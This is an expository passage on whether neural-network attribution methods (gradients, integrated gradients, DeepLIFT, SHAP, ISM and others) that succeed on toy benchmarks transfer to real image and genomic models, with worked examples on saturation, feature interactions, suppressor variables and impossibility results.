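# Do attribution methods that pass toy benchmarks work on real genomic and image models?

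## What attribution methods compute

A neural network uses thousands or millions of learned weights to turn an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of DNA, into one or more output numbers. Nobody can tell by reading the weights why a particular input produced a particular output. An attribution method scores each feature of the input, such as a pixel or a DNA base, for its contribution to one output of the network. The scores for one input form an attribution map. People who work on images usually overlay the map on the photograph as a heatmap, while geneticists print the sequence with each letter's height proportional to its score. A map might help an engineer check whether an animal classifier relies on the animal or on the grass behind it, or help a biologist guess which dozen letters in a long sequence control a gene.

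Developers have often first tried attribution methods on toy benchmarks, small artificial tests in which the tester already knows, or can easily judge, which features matter. Examples include erasing pixels until a network reads one handwritten digit as another, and finding short patterns planted in random DNA. Scientists need to know how well a method's score or rank on such a test predicts its behaviour on a model of real photographs or a real genome. Part of the answer follows from the methods' definitions alone, because most of the methods compute the same numbers on a simple enough network.

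### Photographs, DNA and the missing answer key

An image classifier takes a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, and returns one score per class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has ten classes, and the ImageNet challenge, a standard test on photographs, has 1,000.

A DNA model takes a sequence of the bases A, C, G and T. A "one-hot" code represents each position as four numbers, with a 1 in the channel for the base that is present and a 0 in the other three, so 200 bases become a 4 by 200 grid, like an image one pixel high with four colour channels. The model predicts something a laboratory could measure in a given type of cell. *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* lists the usual targets: the binding of a particular protein,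 chromatin accessibility (how open the packaging around the DNA is) and gene expression.

The proteins that matter most are transcription factors, which bind DNA and change how strongly genes are expressed. Each one recognises a motif, a short DNA pattern, and tolerates some variation in it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of GATA1, with motifs such as GATAA and GATTA. To allow for this variation, biologists store a motif as a position weight matrix, a table with a weight for every letter at every position. Each weight is the logarithm of how often the letter occurs at that position in known binding sites divided by how often it occurs in background DNA. Adding up the weights along a stretch of sequence gives a log-odds score, and a high score means the stretch looks more like a binding site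 than like background DNA. Databases such as JASPAR and HOCOMOCO hold the known motifs, and *Predictive analyses of regulatory sequences with EUGENe* describes the common practice of converting a pattern a network has learned into a position weight matrix and looking it up in these databases.

Real data rarely come with ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which features matter, that could be used to check a map. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) acknowledged that image maps had none and judged its own by eye. A box drawn by hand around the object is a poor substitute, because a network may legitimately use the surroundings. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which the leaf also receives attribution. The paper also points to a deeper problem. When a map looks wrong, the attribution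 method may be at fault, or the map may accurately show that the network has learned something silly.

Attributions are slightly easier to check in genomics, because a laboratory can mutate real DNA and measure the effect. *Single-cell spatial multi-omics and deep learning dissect enhancer-driven gene regulatory networks* compares a model of liver cells with such measurements on six enhancers (stretches of DNA that raise a gene's activity). The human genome has millions of candidate regulatory elements, which Shrikumar and colleagues estimate are roughly 200 to 1,000 bases long.

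### Methods that use the slope

The simplest method uses the gradient, which is the slope of the output as one input value changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant:

S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but calculus supplies a linear approximation close to any given image, with the slopes as its weights:

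wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ, taken at the image in question

The saliency map is the absolute value of this slope at each pixel or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. One backward pass through the network, like those used in training, computes all the slopes at once.

Some attribution methods compute the slope of a model's output with respect to each input, while others compute how much each input contributed to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls the first kind "local" and the second "global", and illustrates the difference with two investments. Their total value after ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ is the 100,000 dollars put into the first and x₂ is the 1,000 dollars put into the second. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment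 is the better place for the next dollar. But the first contributed 105,000 dollars to the total, and the second only 10,000.

Multiplying each slope by the input value turns the one into the other, at least for a linear model:

gradient × input: xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) found in *Not Just A Black Box* that multiplying the gradient by the input gave much better maps than the gradient alone on small photographs. On DNA, three of the four channels at each position are zero, so the product keeps only the gradient for the letter that is present. But Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is coded as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly finds it.

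With one-hot encoded DNA, gradient × input scores can differ between models that make identical predictions. For example, adding 5 to each of the four first-layer weights at one position and subtracting 5 from the constant term doesn't change the prediction for any real sequence, because exactly one of the four channels is on. But it does change the gradient × input score at that position, by 5 if the rest of the network passes the sum through unchanged. The 2016 paper's remedy is to subtract the mean of the four weights from each of them before computing any scores. Without this step, differences in scores between positions may have nothing to do with the model's predictions.

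Gradients on photographs are also noisy. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image by an amount too small for a person to notice, watched the slopes for a single pixel, and found that they swung widely although the predicted class stayed correct throughout. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient map M over n copies of the image with random noise added to each:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise), with noise drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ

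They judged the pictures by eye and found them clearest with σ at 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values. They saw little further change beyond 50 copies.

Other variants change the backward pass. Most of these networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. An ordinary gradient stops at any ReLU whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation also discards the gradient at a ReLU when the gradient itself is negative. This produces sharp pictures, but Shrikumar and colleagues note that it can lose the features that count against a class.

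Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, gives up fine detail. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, slides small pattern detectors over the picture, and each detector in the last such layer produces a coarse grid of activations, Aᵏ. Grad-CAM first averages the slope of the class score over that grid to get one weight per detector, then adds up the grids with those weights and keeps the positive part:

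αₖ = average over all cells (i, j) of ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Grad-CAM map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The final step removes regions that probably belong to other classes. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without this step, the map sometimes covered more than the object and located it less accurately. For VGG, a common image network, the map has 14 by 14 cells, which is enough to locate a dog but may be too coarse for a motif six letters long.

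### Methods that change the input

Other methods change part of the input and run the network again instead of computing gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of a photograph and recorded how the classifier's output changed. The resulting map depends heavily on the size of the covered area. Ancona and colleagues slid grey squares of several sizes over one image, and only the larger squares produced a map centred on the main subject.

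The counterpart for DNA is in-silico mutagenesis, or ISM, which *Uncovering tissue-specific binding features from differential deep learning* traces to DeepBind, an early network for protein binding. It replaces each base in turn with each of the three alternatives:

ISM(position j, base b) = F(sequence with b at j) − F(original sequence)

The result is a grid of the same shape as the input. *CROTON*, a model of gene-editing outcomes, takes 60 bases as input, so its grid of differences is 4 by 60 (with the subtraction reversed). Some researchers keep the whole grid and others keep only the largest change at each position, so a reader should check which was kept before comparing two ISM maps.

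ISM is attractive because each score is a change in prediction that anyone can reproduce. It needs three runs of the model per base, or 600 for a sequence of 200 bases, while a gradient needs a single backward pass. A more important limitation than the extra computation is that ISM changes only one base at a time.

### Methods that measure from a baseline

A pixel's contribution is defined only relative to something else. Several methods make this comparison explicit by comparing the input with a baseline, a neutral input that the user chooses. The DeepLIFT papers call this a "reference".

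The integrated gradients method of Sundararajan and colleagues moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies by the distance that each feature has travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5 percent. If the scores do not add up to roughly F(x) − F(x′), the program needs more steps.

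DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, works with finite differences. It runs the network once on the input and once on the reference, and records for every unit t the difference Δt between its two activations. It then shares out the difference in the output among the inputs under a rule with the name summation-to-delta:

C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ = Δt

where Cᵢ is the contribution of input i to Δt. Dividing a contribution by the input's own difference gives a multiplier, m = C/Δx, which plays the part that the slope plays in ordinary calculus. Multipliers chain together in the same way: multiply along each path from input to output, and add up the paths. For a weighted sum the multiplier is just the weight. For a unit with a single input, such as a ReLU, the standard choice is the Rescale rule:

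m = Δy/Δx

That is the unit's average slope between its reference value and its actual value. This average can be well above zero even when the slope at the actual value is zero.

For photographs, the usual baseline is a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline that has a near-zero score and also carries no signal. A near-zero score is not enough, they warn, because someone could alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, and the attribution map would then contain traces of the alteration. But a black baseline hides black objects, because a feature that doesn't change between the baseline and the input gets zero attribution.

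There is less agreement on which reference input to use for DNA. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users begin by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" *Uncovering tissue-specific binding features from differential deep learning* likens an all-zero input to a black image, though no real sequence has an all-zero position. For their simulated DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues used the background frequencies of A, C, G and T (0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3), and as an alternative averaged the results over several shuffled copies of the sequence. Because the background frequencies sum to one, as a real position does, adding a constant to all four weights at a position does not change that position's total. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* also uses shuffling, comparing each sequence with 20 shuffled versions that keep the frequencies of neighbouring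 pairs of letters but break up the motifs. The resulting map shows what the order of the letters adds beyond those pair frequencies. A map made against all zeros has a different meaning and may look different.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores a feature by how much the model's expected output changes when that feature's value becomes known. The score, called a Shapley value in game theory, is the average of this change over every order in which the features could be revealed. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit receives a share in proportion to what it fed forward, so the total stays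 the same in every layer. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which switches off random parts of the input, records the model's outputs, and fits a small linear model to them, giving most weight to the samples closest to the original input.

### A network that saturates

Shrikumar and colleagues use two tiny networks to show where the methods part company. The first has two inputs and one ReLU:

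y = 1 − max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂)

The output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, when the network saturates and the output stays at 1. A biological equivalent would be a sequence with two copies of a motif, where either copy alone is enough for full activity.

When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, compared with 0 at the baseline where both inputs are 0, so there is a difference of 1 to explain. The gradient is zero for both inputs because they sum to 2 and the output stops rising once the sum reaches 1. Gradient × input is therefore also zero. Setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, so perturbing one input at a time gives scores of zero too. In the biological equivalent, ISM would score both copies of the motif at zero. The output falls only when both inputs are removed together.

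SmoothGrad hardly helps. The gradient is nonzero only when the sum falls below 1. With noise at 20 percent of an input range from 0 to 1, that happens about once in 5,000 draws, and SmoothGrad usually uses 50.

Integrated gradients starts from the baseline and raises both inputs together. The slope for each input is 1 for the first half of the path, where the sum of the inputs is below 1, and 0 for the second half. Each input's average slope is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance the input moves, which is 1, gives a score of 0.5.

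DeepLIFT gives the same scores by a different calculation. The quantity inside the ReLU, 1 − i₁ − i₂, is 1 at the reference and −1 at the input, a difference of −2. The ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, a difference of −1, so the Rescale multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so each input's overall multiplier is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, and each input scores 0.5. The two scores sum to 1, as they should.

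Based on the same observation, Sundararajan and colleagues require that a feature get a nonzero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. Their example is a one-input version of the network, 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, where the gradient fails the requirement. Perturbation would pass it by setting the single input to zero. Perturbation fails only when a second input can take over from the first, which is likely in regulatory DNA because its motifs repeat.

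Saturation can also occur at the end of a network, where a classifier converts its raw score into a probability between 0 and 1. In an example from the 2016 DeepLIFT paper, a feature that alone raises the probability from 0.5 to nearly 1 gets a contribution of 0.5. When a second, equally strong feature is also present, each gets 0.25, although the first has not changed. The paper recommends attributing the raw score instead of the probability.

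The opposite error, a score that is too large, can occur when an input is just above a threshold. For example, the ReLU max(0, x − 10) outputs 0.1 when its input is 10.1. Gradient × input assigns 10.1 to the input and −10 to the constant term, while DeepLIFT with a zero reference assigns 0.1 to the input.

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT do not always agree so well. Consider two ways of building one function:

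f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

Sundararajan and colleagues show that the networks f and g return the same output for every input. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g. A DeepLIFT map therefore depends partly on how the network computes its output, which Sundararajan and colleagues consider a defect. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was still a good and faster approximation to integrated gradients in most of their experiments. The exception was networks that multiply signals together, as some text models do.

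### Inputs that depend on each other

The second network returns the smaller of its two inputs:

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − max(0, i₁ − i₂)

It resembles a gene that needs two factors bound at once, where the scarcer factor limits the gene's activity. Let i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 1, again with a zero baseline. The output is 1.

Raising i₁ slightly doesn't change the output, while raising i₂ slightly raises it by the same amount, so the slopes are 0 and 1. Because i₂ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline, the slopes stay constant and integrated gradients gives attributions of 0 and 1. The Rescale rule gives the same attributions. The ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1. Input i₁ therefore contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, and i₂ contributes 1.

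Yet setting i₁ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, just as setting i₂ to zero does. Someone who read the map as a list of the features the output needs would wrongly leave out i₁.

Shrikumar and colleagues wrote the RevealCancel rule for this case. It splits the change at a unit's input into a positive part Δx⁺ and a negative part Δx⁻, and asks the user to work out the effect of each part twice, once with the other part absent and once with it present. The average of the two is that part's share. With x⁰ for the unit's reference input and f for what the unit computes, the positive share is

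Δy⁺ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

and the negative share follows by swapping the signs. In the network at hand Δx⁺ is 3, from i₁, and Δx⁻ is −1, from i₂. The positive part alone takes the ReLU from 0 to 3. With the negative part already in place, it takes the ReLU from 0 to 2. The average is 2.5. The negative part does nothing alone and removes 1 when the positive part is present, which averages to −0.5. The total contribution of i₁ is then 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and that of i₂ is 0.5 too.

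| Method | Saturating network at (1, 1) | Minimum at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Gradient × input | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Setting one input to zero | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Shrikumar and colleagues call the scores of 0 and 1 misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function, note that the Shapley value splits the credit evenly, and find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. Whether the scores are a mistake probably depends on what the map is for. A biologist who wants to know which binding site to strengthen should look at i₂ and can ignore i₁, but maps of regulatory DNA are more often made to find the sites a gene cannot do without, which requires both.

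RevealCancel has its own drawback, which is that it may give noise a score. When a unit has a threshold and the activity below it is only noise, Rescale correctly passes nothing back, but RevealCancel may consider the positive part of that activity without the negative part that kept the total below the threshold. In their DNA experiments, Shrikumar and colleagues used Rescale in the early layers that detect motifs and RevealCancel in the later layer that combines them.

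### Where the methods cannot differ

No method in the last table gets everything right, and no other method could. Ancona and colleagues explain why with a property they call sensitivity-n, which requires the scores of every group of n features to sum to the drop in output from removing the whole group. In the minimum network, removing either input lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both, so the scores would have to be 1 and 1 but add up to 1. In the saturating network, they would have to be 0 and 0 but add up to 1. One score per feature cannot describe features that can substitute for each other or that depend on each other, so every method gets some groups wrong, and different methods get different groups wrong.

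Most of the methods agree when the model has no saturation or interactions. If the output is a weighted sum of the features, each feature's slope is constant, so integrating, rescaling and removing the feature all give its contribution as its weight times its distance from the baseline. Ancona and colleagues prove that, with a zero baseline, gradient × input, LRP, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and single-feature removal satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only when the model behaves linearly, and that all five are then equivalent. ISM also agrees after a change of sign and scale. Its average over the three alternative bases is −4/3 times the position's contribution measured against a baseline of 0.25 for each letter. The sign is negative because ISM records the effect of losing the original base. The bare gradient still differs, as in the example of the two investments,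 because it leaves out the size of the input.

Real networks can come close to this. Ancona and colleagues found all these methods equivalent on a shallow network trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, because each word contributed mostly independently of the others. Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input on handwritten digits, and concluded that saturation and threshold effects are uncommon in that data. Some methods also agree by construction. In a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, the basic form of LRP is equivalent to gradient × input, so a benchmark that reports the two as separate successes has tested the same method twice.

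The log-odds score for a motif is a weighted sum over letters. If a network only added up such scores, every method that measures contributions from the same baseline would produce the same attribution map. A benchmark built on that network could not rank these methods, even though they might differ widely on genomic sequences where a motif has two redundant copies or two transcription factors work only as a pair.

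## Deciding what a map must be right about

Anyone checking an attribution map has to decide what it should agree with, even if the method handles redundant and cooperating features as well as any method can. A map is faithful if it correctly identifies the features the model uses. It can also be right about which features carry information about the target, the quantity the model learned to predict, or about which features cause the outcome in the world. For a process inside a cell, being right about those causes is called biological validity.

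In DNA, a map can be right about the network and the statistics but wrong about the biological cause. Suppose protein B opens chromatin and protein A does not, but A's motif usually sits next to B's. A's motif then predicts open chromatin, and a network may learn to rely on it. A map that highlights A's motif is right about both the network and the statistics, but mutating that motif in living cells would not change whether the chromatin is open. If the network learned only A's motif, a faithful map would also leave out the real cause. Photographs have the same problem when, for example, a watermark appears mostly on pictures of one class.

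### A feature that helps without being informative

A smaller example, with only two features, separates all three targets. It comes from brain research, where Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagined two sensors. The model has to recover a signal z, such as the presence of an experimental condition. The first sensor picks up the signal plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the disturbance:

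x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

The signal and the disturbance are independent. The best model subtracts one sensor from the other and recovers the signal exactly:

f(x) = x₁ − x₂ = z

If z = 1 and d = 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, and the output is 1. The slopes are 1 and −1, so gradient × input gives scores of 4 and −3. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline give the same scores, as they do on any linear model. But x₂ contains only the heartbeat, so x₂ alone predicts z no better than chance. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction although it has no statistical relationship with the target.

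Neither sensor reading causes z, since tampering with a sensor would not create the experimental condition.

| What the map should show | x₁ | x₂ | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model uses | yes | yes | Change the feature in the computer and rerun the model |
| What carries information on z | yes | no | Measure the feature's association with z over many samples |
| What causes z | no | no | Change the feature in the world and measure z |

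Passing one of these checks is weak evidence that a method will pass the others. Setting x₂ to zero moves the output from 1 to 4, so a deletion test, which removes features and records how the prediction changes, would confirm that x₂ matters. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a more general version of the example, where the noise in the two features can have any correlation. It shows that removing the suppressor increases the model's expected error whenever that correlation is not zero. A good result on a deletion test is therefore evidence of faithfulness, but not that the highlighted features are informative.

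### Whether the suppressor should get a score

Haufe and colleagues hold that x₂ should get no importance if the reader wants to know where the signal is. In their extreme case, a surgeon who uses a classifier's weights to decide which brain tissue to cut might remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. Keeping only the highest weights would not help, since in their second example the best possible classifier gives the suppressor twice the weight of the informative channel. They do not apply this requirement to brain-computer interfaces, where accurate decoding matters more than interpretable weights.

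Their remedy for a linear model is to replace each weight with an "activation pattern", the covariance between the feature and the model's output:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x))

In the two-sensor example, a₁ is the variance of z and a₂ is the covariance of d and z, which is zero.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues turned this position into a general criterion in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). Under this criterion, a feature may count as important only if it is statistically dependent on the target. In their medical example, a disease is equally common in both sexes, but the normal level of a marker for it differs between them. A model that knows a patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees "sex" highlighted may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk.

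They then tested methods on artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class signal occupied the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor occupied the upper left and upper right. Linear classifiers reached near-perfect accuracy at the strongest signal level. The test measured how well each method's scores separated signal pixels from the rest, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. LIME and two methods that shuffle feature values stayed around 0.6, SHAP and LRP did moderately well, and activation patterns came close to 1. But the classifiers used the upper right corner to cancel the distractor. If the test had instead scored methods on finding the pixels the model uses, highlighting that corner would have been correct, and the methods might have ranked quite differently.

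Someone debugging the model needs to see the −3. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to defending that view directly, arguing that the right choice depends on the application. It compares two versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they treat features whose values are not yet known. The interventional version averages over those features as if they were unrelated to the known ones, while the observational version uses the values one would expect given the known ones.

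For the two sensors, suppose that z and d follow normal distributions around zero with the same spread. The interventional scores are again 4 and −3. The observational scores depend on how someone's expected output changes as they learn the readings one at a time. Knowing only that x₁ is 4, they would guess that half of it is signal and expect an output of 2. Learning that x₂ is 3 lowers this to 1, a change of −1. If they learn x₂ first, they learn nothing about z, so the change is 0. The score for x₂ is the average of these two changes, −0.5, and the score for x₁ is 1.5.

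So the version that follows the data also gives the suppressor a score, as Wilming and colleagues found in 2023. This is hard to call an error, because x₂ does carry information on z once x₁ is known. Their criterion considers one feature at a time, which seems too strict for features that act jointly. For example, a gene might be active when exactly one of two motifs is present, with each motif occurring independently in half of all sequences. Neither motif alone would be associated with the gene's activity, so the criterion would exclude both, even though together they determine it. The 2023 paper analyzes only a linear problem and leaves interactions to future work.

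Chen and colleagues support their view with one example of each kind. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's features to their average values one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much more with the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because a linear model's interventional score is exactly the change produced by setting a feature to its average. In the second, they took real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40. But observational scores can credit a feature the model doesn't use. When Chen and colleagues explained a mortality model trained without body mass index, the index still received a score because it was correlated with features the model did use.

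Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, question whether "using a feature" is a clear idea. If the heartbeat in the two-sensor example rises from 3 to 5, the readings become 6 and 5 and the output is still 1. The output depends on x₂ only if someone changes x₂ while holding x₁ fixed, but a real heartbeat always changes both. Yet they also accept that a developer who wants to prune unused inputs needs a list of everything the model uses. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what "important" should mean when nobody has specified a purpose. The score of −3 is correct as a description of the function x₁ − x₂ but wrong as evidence that the second sensor contains the signal.

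Suppressors may also cause less trouble in practice than in the constructed examples. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) added artificial signals to recordings from 38 electrodes in one patient's brain and trained two kinds of linear classifier. Electrodes without a signal rarely ranked in the top ten unless the added signals were weak compared with the noise. This is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from a single patient, and they note that it is hard to know which situation applies in real data.

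### What complete and linear methods cannot infer

Even when a map is meant to be faithful to the model, we still have to decide which fact about the model it should convey. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) is about users who want to infer how a model behaves near a given input, for example whether raising a feature would raise the output. The theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness here can also mean that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over several baselines. Linearity means that the map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps.

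The main assumption is that the class of possible models includes functions made of many straight pieces, a condition that neural networks easily meet. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. Under these conditions, whatever rule the user applies to the scores, there are models on which it does no better than random guessing, meaning that its rate of correct detections is no higher than its rate of false alarms.

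Two models with a single feature show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises with slope 2 until x = 0.75, where it reaches 1.5, and then falls with slope −2. Both models return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising the feature slightly above 1 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. The plain gradient is not complete and fails on the saturating network, but it distinguishes these two models, with slopes of 1 and −2 at the input.

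The same trick works for models with many features. We can add to any model a function of one feature that is zero at both the baseline and the input but varies between them. Integrated gradients gives this function a score of zero, so by linearity the map stays the same even though the model's behaviour near the input changes.

The theorems cover the worst case, so they don't rule out useful maps for some trained networks. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found results close to chance on networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They extend the argument to finding spurious features and to algorithmic recourse, which means finding changes to an input that would reverse a decision.

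Bilodeau and colleagues propose specifying the end task and then querying the model directly. To learn whether raising a feature from 1 to 1.1 would raise the output, a user can run the model at several values in that range. With a DNA model, a user can run ISM to find the single mutation that most reduces the predicted activity, or mutate two motif copies at once if they seem redundant. Bilodeau and colleagues found that repeated queries of this kind can outperform more complicated attribution methods. The number of queries grows quickly for questions about combinations of features, and the answers still describe only the model.

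*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a limit on ranking features across models. If two features are nearly interchangeable, equally accurate models may rank them in opposite orders. No ranking can then match every model, stay the same across models, and always put one of the two features first. A biologist who ranks two correlated motifs from a single trained network may therefore be reporting an order that arose by chance in training.

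### Why axioms do not establish biological validity

Developers often defend an attribution method by listing the axioms it satisfies. Common axioms include completeness, linearity, and a score of zero for any feature that does not affect the model's output. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. If two such methods agree on a DNA sequence, the agreement may come from the shared axioms, so it adds little evidence about the biology.

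These axioms relate the scores to the model's function and the baseline, not to the training data or the cell. A gene's activity might equal the amount of an activator, x₁, minus the amount of a repressor, x₂, where the two amounts vary independently. A perfect model of this gene is x₁ − x₂, the same function as in the two-sensor example. At x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, the map is again 4 and −3, but the −3 now correctly identifies a repressor, whereas in the sensor example it came from a heartbeat. A method that receives only the function, the input and the baseline must return the same map in both cases, whichever axioms it satisfies.

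An attribution method can also satisfy the axioms when the model is poor. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness on a network trained with randomly shuffled labels just as it does on an accurate one. Axioms are still useful for catching defects, such as the zero gradients in a saturated network, and Haufe and colleagues' 2026 paper describes them as meaningful sanity checks that do not provide a notion of correctness.

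Using the training data helps with part of the problem. In the 2023 analysis by Wilming and colleagues, the methods that gave the suppressor exactly zero, including activation patterns, all used statistics of the data. But activation patterns would still highlight x₁ in the two-sensor example, where changing x₁ has no effect on z. To find out whether a highlighted motif controls a gene, a biologist has to change the motif in a cell and measure the effect on the gene.

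## The digit-conversion and planted-motif tests

Changing DNA in living cells is slow, so developers usually try a new attribution method first on data where they know the answer or can compute it with little computing power. Shrikumar and colleagues used two such tests when they introduced the 2017 version of DeepLIFT. In one, they erased the pixels that a method ranked highest for an 8 and measured how far the network's output moved towards another digit, such as a 3. In the other, they planted the motifs of two transcription factors in random DNA and checked whether the attribution maps highlighted them. The Kundaje Lab, which developed DeepLIFT, provides notebooks for running both tests in its *DeepLIFT* code repository.

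### Turning an 8 into a 3

The digit classifier has two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer and an output layer with ten classes, and it classified 99.2 percent of the MNIST test digits correctly. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in all, on a black background with the value 0. To convert a digit from its original class o to a target class t, the tester makes one attribution map for each class and subtracts the second from the first:

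difference for pixel i = Sᵢ(o) − Sᵢ(t)

The tester then sets pixels to 0, starting with the largest difference. Erasing stops at 157 pixels, which is 20 percent of the image, or earlier if no pixels with a positive difference remain. The method's result is the change in the log-odds of the target class against the original class:

log-odds = log(pₜ / pₒ) = zₜ − zₒ

Here p is a class's probability and z is its raw score. The two expressions are equal because the output layer divides every class by the same total, which cancels, so the other eight classes don't affect the result. An erasure that makes the network classify an 8 as a 5 can still count as a good conversion to a 3.

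The following numbers are invented. Suppose an image of an 8 has only three lit pixels and the network simply adds up their contributions.

| Pixel | Score for 8 | Score for 3 | Difference | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the left arc | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 | Erases it first |
| On the right-hand curve | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Erases it second |
| In the middle | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | Keeps it |

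Before erasing, the raw scores are 1.7 for an 8 and 0.8 for a 3, so the log-odds of a 3 are −0.9. After erasing, only the middle pixel is left. The raw scores are then 0.2 for an 8 and 0.5 for a 3, and the log-odds are 0.3. The log-odds have risen by 1.2, so a 3 now scores higher than an 8. The subtraction matters because the right-hand curve has the highest score for an 8 but is also part of a 3. Erasing that pixel alone would raise the log-odds by only 0.1, compared with 1.1 for the left arc alone.

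On a linear network, the change in log-odds is the sum of the erased pixels' differences. Gradient × input would choose the pixels that make this sum as large as possible, and so would the other methods that give the same scores on such a network.

### Results on digits

*c-Eval*, which reused this classifier, lists the conversions as 8 to 3, 8 to 6, 9 to 1 and 4 to 1. Removing strokes can produce all four. The test could not turn a 3 into an 8, because that requires adding ink.

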